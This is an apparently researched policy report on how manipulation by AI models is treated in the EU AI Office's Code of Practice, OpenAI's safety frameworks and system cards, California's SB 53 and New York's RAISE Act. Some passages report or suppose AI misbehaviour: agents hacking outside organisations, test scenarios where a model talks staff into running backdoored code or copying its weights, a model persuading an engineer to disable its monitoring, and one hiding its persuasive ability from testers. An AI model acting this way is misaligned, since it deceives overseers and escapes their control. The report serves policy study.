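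The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. Mätzler also writes that the Office opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. Whistleblowers could help reveal manipulation risks, since company staff may know of worrying test results that outsiders can't see.

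The cases that have become public concern risks other than manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which is based on the Euronews story, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office's requests addressed issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The duties of external evaluation and monitoring also apply to manipulation, so the Office's handling of these cases may affect it indirectly.

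The Commission has also threatened tougher measures. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall over manipulation is hard to imagine at present. The hacking incidents left identifiable victims and evidence of a break-in, while investigators of manipulation would probably have to start from the company's own assessment and judge whether it was good enough.

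Guidance on the Code is still appearing. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. A company can follow the recommendations in the analysis without knowing how to measure manipulation.

In November the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators have access to a developer's models, staff and documents similar to an employee's. One question in the European Commission's *Call for participants* is which systemic risks suit this approach. Manipulation might suit it, because embedded evaluators could study records of real use as well as laboratory tests.

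### Did the duty come before the methods?

A critic could say that the Code obliges companies to measure something nobody yet knows how to measure. The March meeting supports this criticism, as does the removal of the December criterion that methods should exist or be reasonable to develop.

The criticism is strongest for risk tiers. Testers can set a tier for biological weapons by checking whether a model helps a novice with particular steps towards making one. For manipulation, a company might find that its model shifts opinions by five points in a short conversation, but there is no accepted way to estimate from this how likely the model is to swing a referendum. The company must therefore choose its threshold largely by judgement, and it has a commercial interest in choosing a high one.

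In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a related complaint about AI safety in general. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. This leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions that the companies have partly written.

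But even the methods for evaluating biological risk are unsettled. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that these evaluations are difficult to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If a lack of comparable tests were a reason to remove a risk from the list, biological weapons might have to be removed too.

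The Code also anticipates the objection. In the recitals, signatories recognise the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The Code requires tests to be at least state of the art, defined as the forefront of research, so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. This requirement also gives companies a reason to fund that research. Google DeepMind's nine studies of manipulation show that large-scale testing is possible.

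Much of what the Code requires doesn't depend on a precise measure. A company can write scenarios, look for networks of fake accounts, give outsiders access and hand over transcripts without knowing how many votes its model could change. The criticism therefore gives good reason to distrust the tiers that companies set for manipulation in these first years, but much less reason to take manipulation off the list.

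Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. For manipulation, a developer might then have to disclose how large a shift in opinion it considers unacceptable, among which people, and after how long a conversation. The AI Office could compare these answers across companies even before researchers agree on the right ones.

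## OpenAI: persuasion removed in 2025, named again in a 2026 compliance document

Martino Lena wants developers to say publicly how much persuasive power they consider unacceptable. OpenAI did something close to this in December 2023, sixteen months before it removed persuasion from its list.

### The persuasion scale of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a scale from Low to Critical for each of the four dangers it tracked. It argued that strong persuasion is normally expensive, because someone has to talk to voters one at a time or spend weeks polishing a podcast, but that a model can produce material up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined each level of the persuasion scale by the kind of human persuasion a model could match cheaply.

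| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
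| Critical | Persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest | Could help control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

A model only had to argue as well as an average columnist to reach Medium on this scale, because anyone could use it to try to persuade thousands of readers at once.

The gap between Medium and High is very large. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", but the phrase suggests a politician or preacher who changes the course of a country. It is hard to think of an experiment that compares a chatbot with such a person. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

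OpenAI promised not to release a model rated High until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium, and to protect the model from theft. In a worked example about persuasion, it named foreign disinformation groups as likely thieves. If a model stayed at Critical despite its safeguards, OpenAI would have to stop developing it.

The 2023 framework also contained a sample scorecard with invented ratings, whose persuasion tests went well beyond politics. Some measured people's opinions, for instance after a long series of conversations with a digital "friend" that was either a model or a person. Others measured actions, such as giving to charity, installing a browser extension or typing a password into a fake website. In other tests, a model would try to get a biology laboratory to approve a subtly dangerous proposal, or to talk OpenAI's own employees into running code with a hidden back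 door or copying the model's weights to a new location.

### What OpenAI's tests found

To rate GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI set thresholds in advance and compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the Medium rating for persuasion. OpenAI set each model's overall rating to its worst category rating. GPT-4o was rated Low in every other category, so persuasion alone made it a Medium-risk model.

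OpenAI tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. Participants listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and OpenAI measured how much their party preference shifted. The model's clips were 78% as effective as human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as conversations with a person. OpenAI therefore rated the voice version Low. A week later the effects had almost vanished, at 0.8% for the model's conversations and -0.72% for its clips. OpenAI then played participants clips that argued the other side, to undo any remaining influence.

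These results are reassuring about a single clip or conversation with a 2024 model, but they provide little evidence about a long friendship with a chatbot, which OpenAI had imagined in its sample scorecard.

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published its system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI again rated persuasion Medium, because o1's written arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics but no better than those of the best human writers. Another test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. On this test, OpenAI had placed GPT-3.5, from 2022, at the 38th percentile of human persuasiveness, and it placed o1 in the high 80s. It considered the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

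OpenAI also tested models against each other in a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword without arousing its suspicion. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported that o1 succeeded against GPT-4o about half the time before OpenAI added safeguards and about 40% of the time afterwards. Games like this are quick and cheap to run, but success against GPT-4o doesn't show that a model could fool a person.

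Tests on people are slower. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI ran two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final version of o3-mini, a smaller model, and applied the results to the released version. OpenAI (2025) reported in February that it had found no significant increase in safety risk from GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, compared with existing models. Two months later, Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models were rated Medium on persuasion, a level at which the company could release them.

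### The five criteria of April 2025

In 2023 OpenAI had chosen its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, replaced this with five criteria, which OpenAI adapted in part from a framework by Meta. To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets all of them:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
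- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with so few resources of their own.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

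OpenAI discussed persuasion in a single paragraph, most of it about other ways to deal with the problem. It explained the exclusion by saying that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criteria they fail.

The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so the most natural guess is that OpenAI removed persuasion because of severity. But that definition had hardly changed since 2023, when OpenAI did track persuasion. It then defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals", and Version 2 changed "many" to "thousands". A model at the old Critical level, which could make almost anyone act against their own interest, could surely do harm on that scale. If severity was the reason, OpenAI must have come to doubt that a model would ever reach that level, or that persuasion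 alone would cause that much harm.

The "net new" criterion is a poor reason to exclude persuasion, because it counts a harm as new if AI makes it much cheaper, and OpenAI's main worry in 2023 was that AI would make persuasion much cheaper. The difficulty of measuring the risk is a better reason, because ranking a model against a columnist or a Reddit user does not show how likely it is to cause a disaster. Version 2 also relies on automated tests that can keep pace with frequent releases, and a study with thousands of human participants is hard to fit into that schedule. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, though it would explain the timing of the removal.

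OpenAI explained some of its other decisions more fully. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to its list of Research Categories because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to obtain, and it cannot study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It kept researching them because the harm could be so great. For each Research Category, OpenAI promised to develop threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

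Persuasion did not get even this status, although OpenAI had more experience measuring persuasion than nuclear risk. The company said it would continue to study its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effect on users' emotional well-being, but it did not set a threat model or threshold for this work.

In 2023 OpenAI counted deception and social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving up access or information, as persuasion. Version 2 keeps both but moves deception to the Research Category for undermining safeguards and social engineering to the one for long-range autonomy, which covers a model that carries out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The framework therefore still includes research on models that trick an engineer out of a password, but not on models that sway a referendum.

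The new version also dropped the Low and Medium levels, on the grounds that they had played no part in how the company operated. This partly supports the decision to remove persuasion, because a Medium rating had never obliged OpenAI to do anything. Removing it ended a published measurement but took away no safeguard in use.

### What OpenAI offered instead

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would now deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, it also listed its support for laws on content provenance, meaning records of where a picture or video came from.

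In April 2025 OpenAI described the Model Spec as prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views. A user who gets around that rule can use the model's full persuasive ability. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and honesty and transparency. Those values could apply to far more than politics, for example to a chatbot that wears down a grieving customer. But outsiders can more easily tell whether a model has written a targeted political message than whether it has respected someone's agency.

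The restrictions on campaigning apply to customers, so they work best on those who are open about what they are doing. A campaign that hides its identity will break them until it is caught, which depends on OpenAI's investigators. Their work has become more important to the company since 2025. In its 2026 compliance document, OpenAI treats monitoring after release as its main answer to manipulation.

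Provenance is the measure furthest removed from the models. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition developing a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files, and it said it was supporting bills in Florida and California. The California bill it linked to, AB 3211, came from the 2023–24 session and never became law. A law of this kind would mainly help against faked pictures and recordings, and would do little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

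OpenAI called persuasion a problem that needs solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This fits election propaganda, which also involves social networks, broadcasters and electoral authorities. It is less convincing for a private conversation, because the developer may be the only other party who can see it.

### Reactions to the removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay" with the change. He had considered persuasion one of the best things about the 2023 version, since the frameworks of other leading companies left it out. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but argued that no public campaign or labelling law could protect people from a model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into anything.

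Mowshowitz found only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He saw some sense in the requirement, because a company can wait to act if it can repair the damage later. But people who have been persuaded may not want to repair it. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing is wrong, and could convince its own testers that it is not especially persuasive. He also asked o3, a model that OpenAI released just after the new framework, to assess the decision. Its answer described OpenAI's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category.

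Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that its models were near this point. The voice version of GPT-4o changed people's opinions less than a human did, and the effect faded within a week. But Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on current models being dangerous, because he thinks a preparedness policy should track a risk well before it becomes serious. This is a good argument for a Research Category, which would have required little work from OpenAI. It is a weaker argument for a Tracked Category, because OpenAI would then have needed a test for dangerous levels of persuasion, and it had never described one for High or Critical.

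In a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that removing persuasion "seems right to me". He was not very worried about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had focused on, but somewhat more worried about their capacity for manipulation and deception. On this view, if OpenAI made a mistake, it was measuring the wrong thing, because tests of political articles reveal little about whether a model could deceive the people who oversee it.

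Stein-Perlman also gave reasons to doubt that the old framework had protected anyone. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse and to have independent auditors check its results, and he wrote that it ignored both promises. If he is right, the 2023 thresholds for persuasion might not have held back a release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected further reactions for Fortune magazine. An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said it was hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Persuasion is ambivalent in that the same skill can be used to spread a conspiracy theory or to talk people out of one. Goldman and Kahn mention research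 from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question such theories.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its own usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's hubris. She said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is to the framework's threshold for harm. If a chatbot ruins one child's life, the harm is terrible but does not meet a definition that starts at thousands of deaths. OpenAI could reply that its other policies are meant for such cases.

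Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was a mistake to downgrade persuasion while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the company's openness about its risk management. But she saw a possible pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it, which she said would be troubling.

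The ChangeMyView results give Bogen's point some support, because o1 had come within about ten percentile points of the level OpenAI considered superhuman. But OpenAI kept cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk on its list as their ratings rose. In July 2026 it rated its GPT-5.6 models High for both (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and in September it decided that a later model, Astra, had reached Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI is therefore more likely to have removed persuasion because of something specific to that risk, or because it is difficult to test for, than out of a habit of dropping any risk that nears a threshold.

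### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

Thirteen months after removing persuasion from one document, OpenAI named manipulation as a severe risk in another, its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. The category almost certainly comes from the EU Code, since the Code names manipulation and SB 53 does not.

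The definition in OpenAI's framework borrows from the Code but is narrower.

| Element | EU Code, July 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model distorts | Human behaviour or beliefs | Human behaviour |
| Who is affected | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The public and democratic processes, in OpenAI's examples |
| How | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns |
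| Long exchanges and influence people cannot detect | Both named | Neither named |
| Measurable risk tiers | Required | None |

OpenAI's examples follow the word "including", so its definition does not rule out other kinds of manipulation. But it still emphasizes propaganda campaigns, much like the December 2024 draft of the Code, whose wording the chairs later broadened. A chatbot that changes a general's mind over several months easily fits the Code's definition, while OpenAI's would cover it only as a case the examples don't mention.

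OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and describes three tiers of capability for each, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because this area of systemic risk is so new, and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It believes monitoring after release may address many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

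The claim of novelty is only partly convincing. Manipulation was a new legal category, but OpenAI had published a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023, run studies with thousands of people and rated several models. It could have used the old scale as provisional tiers. It did write tiers for loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, although it describes most of those tiers as exploratory.

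Monitoring does have advantages against influence operations. The damage done by a fake grassroots campaign depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whether anyone believes them, and a laboratory test reveals none of this. An investigator who finds 500 accounts requesting similar messages about the same candidate has much better evidence, though by then the messages may already be circulating. A team that looks for coordinated accounts is also unlikely to notice one user, or one adviser, whose long conversation with a chatbot is gradually changing an important decision. Monitoring therefore suits OpenAI's narrow definition, but both overlook this kind of persuasion.

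Monitoring alone also fits poorly with the Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation before release and set measurable tiers for it. In the published summary of its framework, OpenAI accepts the Code's manipulation category but does not yet set tiers for it. The full version, which the AI Office can request, may contain more.

OpenAI regards the two frameworks as compatible. In the newer one, it explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, so it can list manipulation where a regulator requires it and omit it otherwise. OpenAI has never said that it changed its mind about persuasion, and the 2026 document gives no reason to think it has.

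### Later versions and recent system cards

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded an edit to the Frontier Governance Framework's web page in September 2026. The edit changed the page's formatting and wording but not its substance.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for closer monitoring, better alignment and stronger security. It includes deception and unauthorised access as forms of misbehaviour by models, but does not mention persuasion of the public.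 Events had turned the company's attention to break-ins and loss of control, and no comparable incident had forced it to reconsider persuasion.

OpenAI's system cards no longer give a Preparedness rating for persuasion, because it is no longer a Tracked Category. The ratings for GPT-5.6 cover only cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, so there is no persuasion level to compare with the Medium that GPT-4o and o1 received. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra handles several kinds of harmful request more safely than its predecessor, including requests to commit fraud. Manipulation is often used for fraud, so this result is relevant, but it measures whether the model will help with fraud, not how convincing it would be if it did.

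## California SB 53: a definition that never names manipulation

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also has to satisfy California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of the developers' duties depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

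### The definition, part by part

The State of California defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a harm that meets three conditions:

- Size: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion.
- Single incident: all of this harm arises from one incident.
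- Conduct: in that incident the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; or carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If a model spread false rumours that wiped $5 billion off a company's market value, the loss would not meet the threshold.

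The list of conduct is closed, unlike the open-ended examples of manipulation in the EU Code and OpenAI's framework. It covers a model that helps a person build a weapon but not one that helps a person commit theft, because crimes and cyberattacks count only if the model itself carries them out without meaningful supervision.

Three exemptions narrow the definition further. One covers information already available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. This exemption suits weapons, where the danger lies in what the reader learns. It would fit propaganda poorly, because a persuasive chatbot is dangerous for writing a separate reply to each voter, and no website already contains those replies. A developer could still try to invoke it, since most campaign arguments are already in circulation.

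The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably include a lawful military influence operation. The remaining exemption covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer could hardly rely on this exemption if its model wrote the posts for a network of fake accounts.

### Why mass persuasion and harm to users fall outside it

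The lobby group that runs 5,000 fake pensioners before a referendum would not create a catastrophic risk under California's definition, because a manipulated vote kills nobody and destroys no property. If the campaign also set off a riot in which 60 people died, the harm would be large enough, but the group's use of the model would still fall outside the definition, because persuading voters is not on the list of conduct and people are directing the campaign. The closed list of conduct therefore does more than the death threshold to exclude mass persuasion.

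Harm to individual users raises a different problem, because the law requires a single incident but does not define "incident". The model behind a companion app, with nobody supervising it, could invent medical emergencies and persuade 100,000 users to send an average of $15,000 each over a year. The loss would be $1.5 billion and the conduct would be theft by false pretense, so the only remaining question would be whether this was a single incident. California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the law's transparency rules, could argue that one model running one scheme is one incident. A developer could reply that there were 100,000 separate thefts.

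If the same app drove 60 users to suicide in separate conversations, the single-incident requirement would again be an obstacle. The deaths would also fall outside the definition's list unless the Attorney General could show that the model's conduct amounted to murder. California covers companion chatbots in a separate law.

### Where manipulation can still count

Manipulation can fall under the definition when a model uses it to do something on the list. Theft by false pretense means getting someone to hand over property through a false statement, while extortion relies on threats. If an unsupervised model impersonated a finance director and persuaded a bank employee to transfer $1.2 billion, the incident would meet every condition. Neither crime covers manipulation in which a model wears someone down with guilt or flattery while saying only true things.

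The law does not define "cyberattack" either, but it would probably cover an unsupervised model that broke into a power company's systems after tricking an employee into revealing a password.

The clause on evading control could most easily cover manipulation. It does not specify how the model evades control, and it does not require a crime or an absence of supervision. A model that persuaded an engineer to switch off its monitoring would be evading control by manipulation. The risk would still count as catastrophic only if the incident could lead to the deaths or losses that the definition requires.

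The duty to report a model that deceives its developer also depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably not have to report a model that hid from its testers how well it could sway voters. A developer must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

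### SB 1047 and its catch-all clause

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stricter law a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes a model committed with limited human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

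SB 1047 did not name manipulation, but two parts of its definition could have covered it. The crimes it covered included soliciting or aiding someone else's crime, so a model that talked people into violence could have counted. The definition also ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. That clause would surely have covered a campaign that incited a massacre, but a manipulated election is more doubtful, since it isn't obviously a matter of public safety.

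Legislators had seen manipulation described as a serious risk. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, begins by quoting an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The letter lists entrenched inequality, "manipulation and misinformation", and loss of control of autonomous AI. The committee's later summary of what the bill would achieve mentions only loss of control.

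Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of how people used them, and he wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI.

### The working group's report

In June 2025, the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its account of the risks comes from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and its list of malicious uses includes "manipulation of public opinion via disinformation", next to cyberattacks and biological and chemical attacks.

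They then sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. They found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. They found "unclear but growing evidence" for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Manipulation of public opinion appears in neither group, and they did not explain why.

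A later passage on recent evidence has a similar gap. To show that the dangers were growing, Bommasani and colleagues cited OpenAI's February 2025 ratings of Medium for CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy. The passage does not mention persuasion, which OpenAI was still tracking and had also rated Medium.

This sorting directly influenced SB 53. In the law's findings, the legislature names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final vote, reproduces a letter from the bill's sponsors. They quote the report's sentence on growing evidence and describe these as the risks the bill aims to address, but leave out the effects on jobs, which the report included in the same sentence.

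The report cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 1047 had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime a year before the report appeared. The report gave legislators a reason to keep roughly the same list, but not to remove the catch-all clause, which would have let the state respond to grave risks not on the list.

### How legislators narrowed the bill in 2025

The definition changed again between July and September, as the Assembly committee's two analyses of SB 53 show.

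| Element | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting falls in share value |
| Can separate events count together? | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" | No, the harm must come from a single incident |
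| Cyberattacks | The model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions | The model attacks or assists | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Most serious crimes, and soliciting or aiding them | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Human role in those crimes | Limited | Limited | No meaningful role |
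| Catch-all clause | Yes | No | No |

The July wording would have covered the companion app that stole from 100,000 users, since its thefts formed one scheme. It would also have covered more ordinary fraud, because a case could still have met the definition if a gang had given the model a little direction. The lower death threshold is the only change in the table that widened the law after July.

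In its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee wrote that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it attributed the later narrowing as a whole to "opposition concerns". The committee did not say who had asked it to drop "scheme, or course of conduct".

Both analyses describe AI persuasion as a danger of frontier models and put it ahead of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The committee cited research suggesting that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, especially when they have personal information about the user. It described a secret experiment in which researchers used bots posing as real people to change minds on Reddit, including one that claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The committee wrote that such practices at scale "could undermine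 democratic institutions".

A few pages later, the committee explained the bill's scope without mentioning any of this again. It followed the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. It argued that everything on the list would once have required expert knowledge, and that frontier models can now act with little or no human prompting.

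The argument about expertise applies to pathogens and malware but not to theft or extortion, which people have always committed without training. It arguably applies better to persuasion than to theft or extortion, given OpenAI's point in 2023 about the cost of talking to voters one at a time.

Neither the Assembly committee's September analysis nor the law's findings explain why the definition omits manipulation. Anthropic's letter of support, which the committee quotes, does not mention the omission. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups did not mention it either in their objections, which concern small developers, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. Legislators may have wanted to avoid a dispute over free speech, but the committee did not offer that as a reason.

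### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. While it awaited the governor's decision, the Assembly committee compared it with SB 53 and found that the two defined the relevant risks similarly. The RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

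Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that modelled it largely on SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. The negotiations concerned how strictly to supervise developers, and neither the original nor the amended bill names manipulation as a risk.

### Is a countable threshold a good reason to leave manipulation out?

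A threshold measured in deaths and dollars has advantages in a law that carries penalties. No one has to prove what went on in a listener's mind, and an elected Attorney General doesn't have to decide which political messages are manipulative. Business groups were already complaining that the phrase "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety" in the whistleblower rules was too subjective, and they would have had a stronger case against a clause on manipulation.

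However, applying the threshold requires judgement about whether a risk is foreseeable, whether a model's contribution is material and whether human oversight is meaningful. Legislators accepted that vagueness for loss of control.

A critic can also object that the way SB 53 measures harm settles whether manipulation can be catastrophic, without any argument. If only deaths, injuries and property damage count, a stolen election doesn't, however many people it affects and however long the effects last. The committee thought AI persuasion might undermine democratic institutions, but the definition in the bill it was analysing could not count that harm. A supporter of SB 53 could answer that a statute has to limit what it covers, and that "catastrophic risk" is only a label for the harms this one covers. That is a fair defence of the law, but it is no reason to think manipulation is less dangerous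 than the risks on the list.

A countable threshold also doesn't require a closed list. Legislators could have added large-scale manipulation to the list of conduct and kept the minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law would then have covered a campaign that incited a massacre, but not one that swung a peaceful election. Keeping the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have covered mass fraud against individual users, and the harm would have been just as easy to count in either case.

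The omission may also limit the evidence available about manipulation. The sponsors wanted SB 53 to produce more evidence about the risks it covers. Developers must summarise their assessments of those risks, and the state must publish yearly reports on incidents, starting in 2027. These requirements don't apply to manipulation of the public. An employee who found alarming results about a model's influence on voters would not have SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, though California's general whistleblower law protects people who report violations of other laws. OpenAI names manipulation in the framework it publishes under SB 53, but the law defines these frameworks as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General would have difficulty enforcing the part on manipulation.

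SB 53 has no built-in process for revisiting the list in its definition of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

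## Free-speech limits on American laws about AI persuasion

A California law on AI manipulation would have to survive the First Amendment, which stops American governments, including the states, from "abridging the freedom of speech". Legislators may have left manipulation out of SB 53 for that reason, though this is only an inference. But the court cases show why a state takes a bigger legal risk by naming persuasion in a law than by naming biological weapons.

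### How courts judge laws about speech

American courts distrust laws that single out speech for its content. A town can ban all loudspeakers after midnight, but if it bans only loudspeakers used to discuss politics, a court will presume that the ban is unconstitutional. A law that makes a company publish something is usually content-based too, since it specifies what the company has to say.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use when a law compels speech. Both authors work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

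| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, unless they concern commercial speech | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | Laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Laws can survive |
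| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | Most laws survive |

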